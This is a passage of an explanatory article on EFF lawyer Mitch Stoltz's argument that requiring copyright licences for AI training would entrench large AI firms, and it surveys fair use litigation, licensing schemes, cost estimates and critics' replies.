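# Mitch Stoltz on expanding copyright control as a threat to competition and access

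## Who Mitch Stoltz is and the law his argument rests on

Mitch Stoltz is an American lawyer who works on copyright and competition at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online. He and EFF oppose requiring AI developers to get permission to train models on copyrighted works. They argue that only the largest companies could find and pay the owners of millions of works, so a rule meant to restrain those companies would protect them from smaller rivals. They say the rule would also let big publishers, studios and record labels veto research and software, a power EFF believes copyright law has never given them.

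EFF's staff page *Mitch Stoltz* lists a degree in public policy analysis and computer science from Pomona College, a law degree from Boston University and a job "long ago" as a security engineer at Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers. An older biography, Flux's *Mitch Stoltz*, adds that at Netscape he worked on protecting browsers from malware and coordinated the research of hackers on three continents. Before EFF, he was an associate in Washington at Constantine Cannon, a law firm with a large antitrust practice.

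Stoltz is now EFF's IP Litigation Director. He takes copyright and trademark cases that affect free speech, for clients such as software developers, website owners and nonprofits. He also leads EFF's working group on antitrust and competition, whose members litigate, lobby and write about the harm monopolies do to internet users. His argument about AI involves both areas of his work because it concerns copyright as a source of market power.

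### Copyright, training and fair use

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or whoever has acquired the rights, exclusive control over certain acts, chiefly copying the work and distributing copies to the public. It covers expression, such as the wording of an article or a lyric, but not facts, ideas or styles, which anyone may use.

Building a large language model (the AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) involves copying at more than one point. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the lawsuits against OpenAI, briefly describes the process. A developer collects and stores a vast amount of text. It then copies those works again, converts them into numbers that represent the meanings of words and their relationships, and feeds them through the model, which learns patterns and uses them to predict what text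 comes next. Users see only the answers the model generates from their prompts. The fight over licences is mainly about the earlier copies, which exist even if the finished model never repeats a sentence of its training data. A developer with no legal defence for making those copies would be liable to the copyright owners.

The defence that developers plead is fair use. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

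1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets stronger protection than a table of facts).
3. How much of the work the user took, relative to the whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four factors together, case by case, and in practice the first and fourth matter most. For the first, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, rather than substituting for the original.

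In *Fair Use Is A Right. Ignoring It Has Consequences*, Stoltz (2026) applies the fair use test to a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. He describes EFF's case for Channel 781, a group of volunteers in Waltham, Massachusetts, who posted clips of city council meetings recorded by the local public access station. The station sent YouTube several takedown notices, and YouTube deactivated the group's channel days before a municipal election. He argues that every factor favoured the volunteers: the recordings had no creativity, the clips were short, the station lost no money, and the group added its own perspective through its titles and selection. He writes as the group's lawyer, but the example illustrates well that a copyright owner may neither forbid a fair use nor charge for it.

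Commercial AI training seems to have a weaker case under the same factors. Developers copy whole works, many of them highly creative, and sell access to what they build, so the defence depends heavily on the new purpose and the market effect. Those two factors used to favour the same side, since a use with a new purpose rarely took customers from the original. The copyright attorney Barbara Bruni argues in *Training on Trial* that this no longer holds for generative AI, because a model can serve a quite different purpose from a novel and still produce text that competes with novels. Much of the current litigation is about whether that competition should matter under copyright law.

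### Three kinds of licence

If training is not fair use, developers need licences, but licensing schemes differ in who can refuse and who sets the price. EFF opposes a licensing requirement, which could come from Congress or from a court that rejects the fair use defence. Each developer would have to find and bargain with each copyright owner, and any owner could refuse. The competition argument applies fully here, because a newcomer would have to find the owners, pay them and risk being refused.

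Voluntary deals are legally different. EFF reported that by early 2025, OpenAI and Google had made multimillion-dollar agreements with Reddit, the Wall Street Journal and others, in a training-data market worth $2.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that publishers can also sell developers access to real-time or paywalled material, however courts rule on fair use. EFF worries that even private deals entrench the best-funded and earliest companies. But its complaint is about firms paying to avoid lawsuits, and a ruling for fair use would not stop them from doing so.

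Under a compulsory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse permission, and a law or public body sets the price. US law already has one for musicians who record their own version of a published song. A similar licence for AI training would remove owners' veto and most of the bargaining, leaving only the fee and the paperwork for EFF to object to. The strength of that objection would depend on how the fee was set. A fee for each work could shut out a start-up that trains on millions of works, whereas a start-up with no revenue would pay nothing if the fee were a small percentage of revenue.

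Another way to deal with the search problem is a collective licence, in which one organisation sells permission for all the owners it represents, as ASCAP does in the US for public performances of songs. But owners can usually decline to join, and an organisation that controls a whole repertoire has market power, which should concern an antitrust lawyer as much as a large AI company does. The law professor Matthew Sag doubts that the model could cover enough rights. He argues that it can handle millions, but training data involves billions. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House nonetheless suggested enabling "collective rights systems", while leaving open when a developer would need a licence.

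People use these terms inconsistently in the debate. Sag, for example, writes "compulsory licensing" when he summarises the Justice Department's warning about barriers to entry, but the Department was warning about an ordinary licensing requirement. An argument that works against one scheme may not work against another, and EFF's argument is strongest where owners can withhold permission.

### What Stoltz has put his name to on AI

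Stoltz's own public record on AI consists mainly of one co-written blog post and one amicus brief (a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case). There seems to be no publicly available interview, talk or testimony in which he discusses AI training.

The post, *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, is dated 21 May 2025. Techdirt, a technology site that republished it, credits both Stoltz and Tori Noble, an EFF staff attorney. It responds to a 108-page report that the Copyright Office released on 9 May. The report does not bind courts. In *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) found support in the report for both sides, but understood the Office to say clearly that fair use cannot excuse certain kinds of training.

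Stoltz and Noble's main complaint is that the Office judged training by what people might later do with the finished model. They also reject its theory of market dilution, under which AI output can harm copyright owners merely by competing with their works, and they deny that lost licence fees count as harm when the use is fair. On competition, they write that getting permission at the necessary scale is "daunting for even the biggest and wealthiest AI companies, and impossible for smaller competitors". They later warn that preferring private licensing to users' rights would greatly expand the market power of major media companies. These two remarks summarize the later argument, though the post gives no cost figures to support them.

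The fuller version came on 27 April 2026, in EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and EFF urged the court to rule for Anthropic without a trial. Corynne McSherry, Stoltz and Noble are named as EFF's attorneys on the brief, which McSherry signed. They argue that having to license millions of works would raise "massive barriers to entry for smaller competitors", and they declare that no party wrote the brief or paid for it. Nobody outside EFF can tell which paragraphs Stoltz drafted, if any, but a lawyer who appears as counsel takes professional responsibility for the argument. The brief is the most detailed statement on AI that carries his name.

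People other than Stoltz write most of what EFF publishes on the subject. Noble (2026) made the monopoly case at greater length in *Copyright Kills Competition*. The latest restatement, from October, is *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, by McSherry and Noble (2026). The comments that EFF (2023) sent to the Copyright Office give an address for Kit Walsh, who went on to direct its legal work on AI. Stoltz's name is also missing from the brief that EFF (2026) filed in August in the Mosaic litigation, jointly with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The speakers at a public discussion of generative AI that EFF held in November 2025 were Noble and Katharine Trendacosta, according to Information Today's *EFFecting Change Webinar Explores the Hype and Fears Around Gen AI* (2025). Given his job, Stoltz may well agree with all of it, but these documents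 show only EFF's position.

His earlier signed writing suggests that the position is his own. In April 2024 Stoltz attacked a film industry plan to have courts block whole websites for infringement. He also criticised technology companies, which he said had turned from innovators into "behemoths", but argued that the new power would hurt ordinary users, not Big Tech. He reasons about AI in much the same way, which partly answers those who see EFF's stance as a defence of the technology industry.

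### Where the law stands

In June 2025, as Bruni recounts, two federal trial judges in California found it fair use to train AI on lawfully acquired books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* Judge William Alsup called the use "transformative—spectacularly so". He held separately that Anthropic's library of pirated books was infringing, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta* Judge Vince Chhabria did not regard the pirated origin of the books as decisive, and Meta won. But he took market dilution seriously, which Alsup had dismissed as speculative. The plaintiffs lost on that point because they had not produced the evidence, so a better-prepared plaintiff might win before the same judge. Both judges refused to count lost training-licence fees as market harm, as EFF stresses in the Concord brief. That may be the most useful part of the two rulings for Stoltz's position, because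 if such fees counted, owners could defeat fair use by offering a licence.

Neither decision binds other courts, and Bruni counted nearly a hundred active US copyright suits over generative AI in spring 2026. On 1 September the U.S. Department of Justice intervened in the largest group, the New York cases against OpenAI brought by the New York Times, book authors and others. It told Judge Sidney Stein that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that he should assess training separately from a model's output. It also made a competition argument very close to EFF's, warning of an "oligopoly on LLM training" if only the largest companies can pay for licences.

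That helps EFF, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Department gives no figures on cost, writes that only the largest companies "might" have the capital, and in a footnote takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible, whereas EFF calls licensing on the scale of the big web datasets virtually impossible. The Department also openly relies on the administration's policy of American dominance in AI, and it dismisses the Copyright Office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare". Sag, who agrees with most of the filing and has argued for fair use in court, points out that Stein is free to ignore it. He also thinks the Department separates training from output too sharply. He argues that if a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and it reliably produced close copies of their characters and plots, a court could infer a good deal about why the developer had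 copied the books.

One appellate ruling has followed, on a different question. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to broaden Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Mullin 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, EFF). Plaintiffs in several AI cases had used that section to sue over the removal of attribution information from their works. The decision makes it harder to use such claims to get around fair use, but it does not rule on fair use. At the end of October, whether AI training is fair use still depended on the facts of later cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Third Circuit could rule on that question in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a dispute over a legal research tool that was before it in early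 September.

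## How a licensing requirement would favour large AI companies

The fair use question is still open, so EFF's claim that a licensing requirement would protect the largest AI companies is a prediction. It depends on several steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Why the cost falls hardest on small developers

A general-purpose language model needs a lot of training text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual range at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At roughly 100,000 tokens a book, that is two million to 200 million books.

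A developer who needed permission would have to find a great many copyright owners. Carrier and Slater (2025) explain in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* why this is difficult. There is no official registry of works and owners. Copyright attaches to web pages automatically, and the pages move or disappear. People who comment on Reddit or a newspaper's site own the rights to their comments. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and old publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher controls the training rights.

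The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over pirated books that Anthropic downloaded, offers a rare measure of how many copyright owners a search can find. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the company downloaded more than seven million books, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works, partly because a book needed a US copyright registration and an ISBN or Amazon number to qualify. A professional administrator then compiled contact details for 97% of the publishers and 66% of the authors. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that, after a judge approved the deal in July 2026, Anthropic's deputy general counsel said more than 91% of the authors and publishers had claimed their share. So a determined search can reach most owners of registered books, given most of a year, a court's authority and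 $1.5 billion to distribute, but web pages have no ISBNs or similar numbers to search by.

The cost of this work depends on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on how many customers the developer has. If searching and negotiating cost $10 million, a company with 10 million customers could recover that at $1 each, while a newcomer with 10,000 customers would need $1,000 from each. Licence fees may behave differently, because an owner can choose to charge a small firm less, but a lower fee would not reduce the cost of searching and negotiating.

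Copyright owners can also refuse to license their work. Carrier and Slater expect them to turn down technologies that threaten their existing business, as Westlaw did with the start-up Ross Intelligence, and to neglect uses that pay little, such as models for biomedical research. Refusals hurt large developers too, but a large developer can offer more money, or train on the work anyway and settle the lawsuit.

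Some incumbents would need fewer licences. Meta's and Google's terms of service already let them train on what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, each of which has more than a billion users. Anthropic has no social network, so it would have to buy licences as a newcomer would, but it has far more money to spend on them.

The largest AI companies are fighting hard against a licensing requirement, which is odd if it would help them. On the day EFF filed its Concord brief for Anthropic, Constantine Cannon (2026), Stoltz's former law firm, filed another on behalf of two technology advocacy groups. The companies presumably expect licences to cost them more than they would gain from having fewer rivals. They also want to defeat claims for past copying. In their second suit against Anthropic, the music publishers seek over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA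 and more file amicus brief backing music publishers against Anthropic* (2026). The companies' opposition doesn't refute EFF, since a rule can hurt every developer and still hurt the small ones more. The large companies would be poorer in absolute terms but would face less competition.

### Checking the evidence in the Concord brief

In the brief that carries Stoltz's name, EFF says that the barrier "isn't a hypothetical concern" and cites the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. EFF quotes the agency as warning that the data needed to train a model may keep new players out, especially if "rightsholders" use their control to distort competition. The FTC's staff did warn about the data barrier, but the word "rightsholders" is EFF's. In their original post, from June 2023, the staff referred to any company, or handful of companies, that controls essential inputs,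 and did not discuss copyright licences. They attributed the data barrier to the user data that established firms have gathered over many years and to those firms' better scraping tools.

A publisher with a huge catalogue could fit the FTC's description, so EFF's extension is reasonable, but the agency didn't make it. The difference matters because incumbents would keep their user data even if courts ruled for fair use, though a licensing requirement would make that data more valuable.

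The brief's argument is better supported for open datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, wrote that research on models linking images and text was concentrated in a few industrial laboratories, which kept their data private. OpenAI, for example, had released its CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them. The LAION group started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, and extracted images that came with a text description. They discarded about 90% of some 50 billion images and published links and captions for 5.85 billion. They downloaded the images using roughly 300 small cloud servers with 1 GB of memory each. Models they trained on 400 million of the pairs matched CLIP or came close, and other developers used subsets of the data to build the image generator Stable Diffusion.

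It is hard to imagine anyone assembling such a dataset by negotiation. Carrier and Slater note that Stability AI, which commercialised Stable Diffusion, was worth about $1 billion when the model became prominent, and that the model had trained on more than two billion images. A fee of 50 cents an image would have consumed the company's entire value. They use this calculation to show how little artists would earn, but it supports the argument about barriers to entry equally well. The LAION group also needed a supercomputer for its training runs, an obstacle that no copyright rule removes.

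For text, EFF relies on a study for the Mozilla Foundation, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024). Baack took language models from two regularly updated academic surveys and checked each model's research paper to see whether its developers had used Common Crawl. Of 47 text models published between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 (64%) were developed using it. The true share may be higher because some developers, including OpenAI for GPT-4, disclosed nothing about their data. Baack left out image generators and models adapted from earlier ones, and found a complete list too difficult to compile.

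The count shows that developers relied heavily on the archive, but not whether they would have failed without it or how many companies entered the market because of it. The brief says the study found that the data "led to improved competition". Baack also credits Common Crawl with making development more competitive, but more cautiously, writing that it "arguably" helped smaller players. The evidence for that judgement is mostly interviews with two Common Crawl staff members and a reading of documents. Baack interviewed no model builders.

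In the conference version, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI run their own web crawlers, whereas almost every other developer that discloses its sources seems to use Common Crawl. A licensing requirement would cover the private crawls too, but their owners have the money to replace any data they lost.

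EFF's figure for the archive, more than 9.5 petabytes, dates from mid-2023, and Common Crawl added 2.16 billion pages in October 2026 alone. The figure overstates the licensing task because it includes the code behind each page and many repeat visits. Baack reports that about half of each crawl comes from addresses that earlier crawls covered. Developers then filter the data before training. The remaining data still comes from so many sites that EFF is surely right to rule out separate deals with each owner.

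Fair use would not guarantee a supply of training data either, because a site does not have to let a crawler in even if a court would excuse the copying. Common Crawl obeys sites' instructions not to crawl them, and the New York Times and Facebook were already blocking it in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that such restrictions were spreading rapidly across the web.

### Researchers and open projects

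EFF makes a separate case for text and data mining, in which researchers use software to find patterns in large collections. In its series on AI and copyright, EFF says that researchers have relied on fair use for a decade and often cannot afford licences at the scale they need. It adds that empirical studies find such research more common in countries whose copyright law protects it. This suggests that legal protection encourages the research, though those countries may also fund it better.

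Some of EFF's examples are poorly chosen. It mentions telescope data and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but measurements of stars and proteins are mostly facts, which copyright doesn't cover. The Concord brief has better examples, such as automated reviews of academic literature, which require copying articles.

For journal articles, bargaining is a bigger difficulty than finding the rights holders. Members of STM, the academic publishers' association, publish over 60% of English-language journal articles, according to the *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) that STM filed with AAP and N/MA, the associations of US book and news publishers. A university knows whom to ask for a licence but has little leverage in negotiating one. An exemption for research would solve this, and Carrier and Slater note that more countries are adopting limits on copyright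 for text and data mining.

Open-source developers can already train models without buying licences. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and two open models trained on it. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents another large collection for open research, which its creators say Anthropic already uses. A licensing requirement would therefore allow open development to continue but confine it to old works and whatever newer material people have chosen to share, while richer companies could also license current journalism and fiction.

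### A worked example

Anthropic's $1.5 billion for 482,460 books comes to about $3,100 each, before lawyers' fees. At $3,000 per book, a dataset of 100,000 books would cost $300 million. A start-up that had raised $30 million would need ten times its capital to buy it. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, according to an announcement cited in the Concord brief of AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild (2026), so the dataset would cost it 1% of that round.

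The settlement, however, resolved claims about pirated copies and did not set a price for a licence. It covers only conduct before 25 August 2025, gives no permission for future training and requires Anthropic to destroy the files. Wolters Kluwer attributes the sum to the threat of statutory damages, which could have reached $150,000 a book, or $72 billion in total. Anthropic had already won on training with lawfully acquired books, so the $3,000 mainly reflects the risk of a trial. A licence might cost far less, or more for a book in great demand.

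Buying and scanning books costs money even when no licence is needed. Carrier and Slater say that Google spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, or very roughly $5 to $20 each. The table uses an assumed cost of $30 to buy and scan each book. It also shows the cost of a compulsory licence at 2% of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million and a leading lab that earns $20 billion. The rate and the revenues are invented.

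| Terms for 100,000 books | Start-up that raised $30 million | Lab that raised $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at $3,000 a book | $300 million (10 times its funds) | $300 million (1% of its funds) |
| Fair use, buying and scanning at $30 a book | $3 million (10%) | $3 million (0.01%) |
| Compulsory licence at 2% of revenue, per year | $40,000 (0.13%) | $400 million (1.3%) |

Both companies would still have to obtain the books under either licence. But the revenue share reverses the result, because the lab pays 10,000 times as much as the start-up and a larger share of its funds. A university would pay no fee if research were exempt.

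Open models are a weak point in both designs. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue to share, although companies that build on the model may earn a great deal. Copyright owners would probably demand a minimum fee or a charge on those companies. A research exemption also needs a boundary. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended their LAION dataset for academic research only, but it still helped produce a commercial image generator.

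### What publishers, labels and other critics reply

Record labels and publishers say that licensing would help competition. The RIAA, the labels' trade association, told the Concord court in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that a workable market for licensing music already exists, and that making Anthropic use it would not halt AI development. According to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026), the publishers and the Authors Guild added that a healthy licensing market gives developers high-quality material to train on.

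The two groups also claim that licences bring legal certainty. EFF concedes this for incumbents, who can pay to avoid being sued. The benefit to a small developer is limited, because a licence protects it only against the owner who granted it. If training were not fair use, a start-up that licensed one publisher's catalogue and copied 100,000 other registered books would face statutory damages of at least $750 a book, or $75 million. A fair use ruling or a licence that covered nearly everything would give it more certainty.

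The publishers went further in August in the Mosaic case, which concerns models from the software company Databricks. AAP, N/MA, and STM argue that without licensing, only large, integrated firms could take part, since they already have the money and infrastructure to build massive datasets. They list agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also with much smaller firms such as Consensus, Particle and ProRata, which has signed more than 500 publications. The list is the best evidence that small companies can get licences, but it combines licences for training with licences for other uses, such as looking up articles to answer a question. ProRata runs an AI search engine and Particle runs a news platform. The publishers identify no small firm that has licensed enough text to train a general language model from scratch.

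The market is hard to measure. AAP, N/MA, and STM value it at $7.47 billion, but the title of the research they cite refers to AI training datasets in general, which may include much more than licensed books and articles. A similar report that the publishers and the Authors Guild cited in Concord gave a figure of $2.62 billion for 2024. Umair Kazi, the Guild's policy director, told NPR that licensing deals "are still rare" because the big AI companies are all in litigation over training.

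AAP, N/MA, and STM argue that licences would not halt AI, citing Databricks' valuation of $188 billion and the $2 trillion that investors hope Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. They also quote Judge Chhabria's remark in the Meta case that companies which really need the works will find a way to pay. This evidence concerns companies that can afford licences, so it doesn't answer EFF's point about those that can't.

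Terry Hart offers a stronger reply on the copyright blog Copyhype (2025). He was answering Carrier and Slater, but his objections also apply to EFF. He says nobody calls engineers' salaries or chip prices a threat to competition, and asks why paying authors should be treated differently. He also argues that unlicensed data is expensive and already favours incumbents. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars on scanning to get text that other companies wouldn't have. Hart cites the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who reasons that if nobody can charge for data, only large companies that can fund it from other income will be able to produce it.

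Going by the table, Hart is right about books, which would take a tenth of the start-up's money even at $30 each. He is less persuasive about web text, which newcomers can get free from Common Crawl. Developers would also normally pay a licence fee on top of the cost of collecting and cleaning data, unless the owner supplied clean files as part of the deal. Barnett argues that in the longer run, if writers and publishers earned too little to continue, developers rich enough to commission their own material would do best. EFF's brief doesn't address that possibility.

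Hart blames the AI companies for the lack of a proper licensing market. Meta, for example, began to seek licences and gave up after finding most of the works on a pirate site. Hart expects voluntary collective licences and new intermediaries to bring costs down if developers stop resisting. The Copyright Clearance Center, a long-established licensing organisation, already sells collective licences designed for AI systems.

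The law professor Dennis Crouch agrees with much of EFF's analysis of the problem but prefers a different solution. In *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data*, Crouch (2025) warns that large upfront payments favour incumbents. He proposes a statutory or collective licence for training data, at a cost that doesn't exclude newcomers and perhaps with an opt-out for owners. This seems the most serious challenge to EFF's position, because it would pay owners without requiring millions of negotiations. But an opt-out would give owners back part of their veto, and a collective seller's market power would remain a problem. Pomeroy, in *Anthropic's Deal with Book Authors Won't Be Enough*, wants news publishers to organise collectively for fair payment. She was writing for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, so concern about corporate power doesn't always lead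 to EFF's view of copyright.

### How much data matters beside computing power

A licensing requirement would matter less to competition if something other than data kept newcomers out. The FTC's staff also listed talent and computing power, and noted that only a handful of firms provide the cloud services that new entrants usually rent. They thought the cost of training a model from scratch might by itself leave the best models with a few incumbents. A start-up would still have to pay for chips even if its training text were free. Carrier and Slater also accept that data is only one of many considerations.

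The FTC also described a cheaper way to enter the market, in which a company adapts an open model trained by someone else, using a much smaller dataset and sometimes consumer hardware. A licensing requirement would affect such a company mainly through the supply of open models. If fewer groups could afford to train and release them, the company would have fewer to choose from.

Economic research has not settled how much of the barrier to entry is data. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that access to data is not currently a barrier in generative AI, because developers can get it from open sources or buy it. But open datasets such as Common Crawl contain copyrighted pages that nobody licensed, so easy access today is weak evidence against EFF's position on a market in which developers could no longer use them. Barnett's 2025 article reaches the opposite conclusion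 from EFF by reasoning about incentives rather than counting entrants. The 2026 studies that the publishers cite measure how AI-generated books affect the book market. No study from either year seems to have measured how a licensing requirement affects the number of companies that train models.

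## How new rights over training would widen owners' control

Besides the barrier to entry, EFF objects that new rights over training would extend owners' control to the facts, ideas and style that copyright leaves free. This objection would stand even if licences were cheap. In *Yonay v. Paramount* (2026), for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the heirs of a journalist whose magazine article had inspired *Top Gun*. The sequel shared the article's subject, which copyright does not protect.

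A person can learn the conventions of spy fiction by reading it, but a developer has to copy the books to train a model on them, and copyright restricts copying. An owner who could refuse permission would therefore block a model's access to the book's wording and to everything in it that copyright doesn't protect, such as genre conventions. So EFF calls a licensing requirement an expansion of copyright, even if a court imposes it under the existing statute.

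The best precedent for this view is probably *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit found fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright doesn't protect. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases that such reverse-engineering rulings don't fit AI training. One difference is that Accolade wanted technical information about compatibility, whereas a language model writes well partly because its developer trained it on other people's writing.

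Owners already have the exclusive right to copy, so publishers argue that the new thing would be an exemption for copying millions of whole works without paying, not a right over training. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, quotes a brief by the Association of American Publishers and three other groups against the "uncompensated appropriation of the creative labor of thousands, if not millions". One of the three, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells AI licences.

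The publishers are right that the exclusive right to copy is old, but fair use, which limits that right, is old too. Whether a ruling against developers would expand copyright depends on the court's reasons. EFF's argument that it would is strongest if the court's reason is competition from works that copy nothing.

### Market dilution

Under the fourth fair use factor, courts have usually asked whether people take the copy in place of the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria described a less direct kind of substitution. A model trained on books can produce so many competing books so easily that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if no new book copies an old one. He thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but that lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales and fewer people would then write them.

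The Copyright Office had reached a similar view a month earlier, in the pre-publication version of its report on AI training. For example, it said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. The Office admitted that this was uncharted territory, but it read the word "effect" in the statute as broad enough to include such losses. It also expected AI music to dilute royalty pools. The music publishers suing Anthropic make that argument about Spotify, which divides a pool of money according to plays. If a publisher's songs get 10 of every 100 plays, the publisher receives 10% of the pool. If AI songs add 25 plays, its share falls to 8%.

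In the Concord brief, EFF first answers that the court must judge Anthropic's own copying, which served to build a general-purpose text generator. EFF treats what customers later do with Claude as someone else's use. This separation is hard to maintain, because EFF itself relies on the Google Books ruling, in which the court looked closely at what users of Google's search tool could see. Sag (2026), whose *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* supports neither side, would also judge whether training is transformative by a model's output under realistic conditions.

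EFF made a better version of the point in August in the Mosaic case. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), McSherry and Noble point out that copyright already has rules on when a toolmaker is liable for what its customers do. Under the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, a company isn't liable merely for providing a service that it knows some people will use to infringe. It would be odd if customers' lawful novels counted against a developer when customers' infringements might not. But a developer has copied the works itself, which Cox, an internet provider, had not done.

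EFF's second answer in Concord is that dissimilar works are not substitutes in the legal sense. The Google Books court accepted that someone who finds a fact in a displayed snippet may never buy the book, but it did not count that lost sale because the author doesn't own the fact. EFF applies the same reasoning to musical style. A new song may satisfy a listener who wanted something like an old one, but the old song's owner never owned its style. This is the most persuasive of the three answers because it would hold however large the losses were. Owners can reply that Google's tool did not write books, whereas a developer copies all of an author's expression to build a tool that does.

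The third answer is that Congress should decide whether a new technology needs new rights. EFF recalls that portrait painters feared the camera, yet portrait painting revived and painters earned money from photographs of their work. This anecdote is weak evidence of how AI will turn out. The constitutional argument for leaving the decision to Congress is more serious, but it doesn't clearly favour developers, because Congress left fair use to the courts and a ruling that exempts all training would also be a major policy choice.

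Stoltz made a more factual objection in the post he wrote with Noble, which Techdirt republished as *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training*. They call it speculation that fans of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels would buy random romances instead. They are probably right about Quinn, but she is a bestselling author, and Chhabria's later opinion was about obscure ones. When EFF reused the example in the Mosaic brief, it allowed that Quinn might lose sales but argued that she would have no claim unless the new books were substantially similar to hers.

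The same brief gives the example of Naomi Novik, who told Congress in 2014 that she had learned to write through fan fiction. She went on to publish fantasy novels that presumably competed with the books she had learned from. EFF argues that dilution would count such competition against the fan fiction. Authors Alliance, a writers' group that supports OpenAI's side, has the same worry. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the group's warning that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". But a court could try to confine the rule to machines. Judge Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Chhabria rejected the comparison because no child can turn out countless competing works.

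Whether dilution counts at all is a question of law. If it does, owners must still prove it. Albanese reports that in October Judge Stein struck some of their evidence, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI said the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies having a conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose striking the study.

Proving causation may be a bigger problem. In the Mosaic brief, EFF cites MIT research suggesting that each training example matters less to any one output as the dataset grows. If so, a novelist would struggle to show that copying her book, rather than millions of others, caused the flood of competing works. Sag considers individual rights a poor fit for such collective harms, though he accepts that some indirect substitution could count in the right case. His view could allow a claim by an author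 whose books made a real difference to what a model produces, without giving every owner a claim against every competitor.

### Lost licence fees

Owners also say that training without a licence costs them the licence fee. EFF replies that this argument is circular. Suppose a critic quotes four lines of a poem in a review, and the poem's publisher announces a $50 fee for such quotations. If the unpaid $50 counts as market harm, it weighs against fair use, and the critic may need a licence. But the publisher was owed the $50 only if the quotation was not fair use in the first place.

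The Supreme Court warned of this "danger of circularity" in *Google v. Oracle*, as EFF notes in the Concord brief. Chhabria and Alsup refused to count such fees for much the same reason. Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs were not "legally entitled to monopolize" the market for training licences.

The OpenAI cases are in New York, though, where a 1994 ruling makes the objection less secure. In that case, Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, counted the lost fees because publishers already had a workable licensing system. It tried to avoid circularity by counting only markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The Copyright Alliance cites the ruling and argues that there is now a robust market for training licences. But the same court held in 2006 that owners can't claim fees for transformative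 uses, and Sag takes that position on AI. So lost fees may matter much less if Stein finds training transformative.

The Copyright Office preferred a compromise that would count lost fees where licensing is feasible and ignore them where it isn't. But this would let deals between rich companies and large publishers weaken the defence for everyone else, which connects EFF's argument about control to its argument about competition. Each agreement would be further evidence of a working market, including against a start-up that couldn't afford to take part in it.

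### Duties to disclose and to prove where data came from

Owners could also gain control through disclosure requirements. California's A.B. 412 would make developers identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works they used for training. The argument for it is that developers rarely publish their training data, so an author may have no way of knowing whether a company copied her book, which she needs to know to enforce her rights. Disclosure alone wouldn't entitle her to payment.

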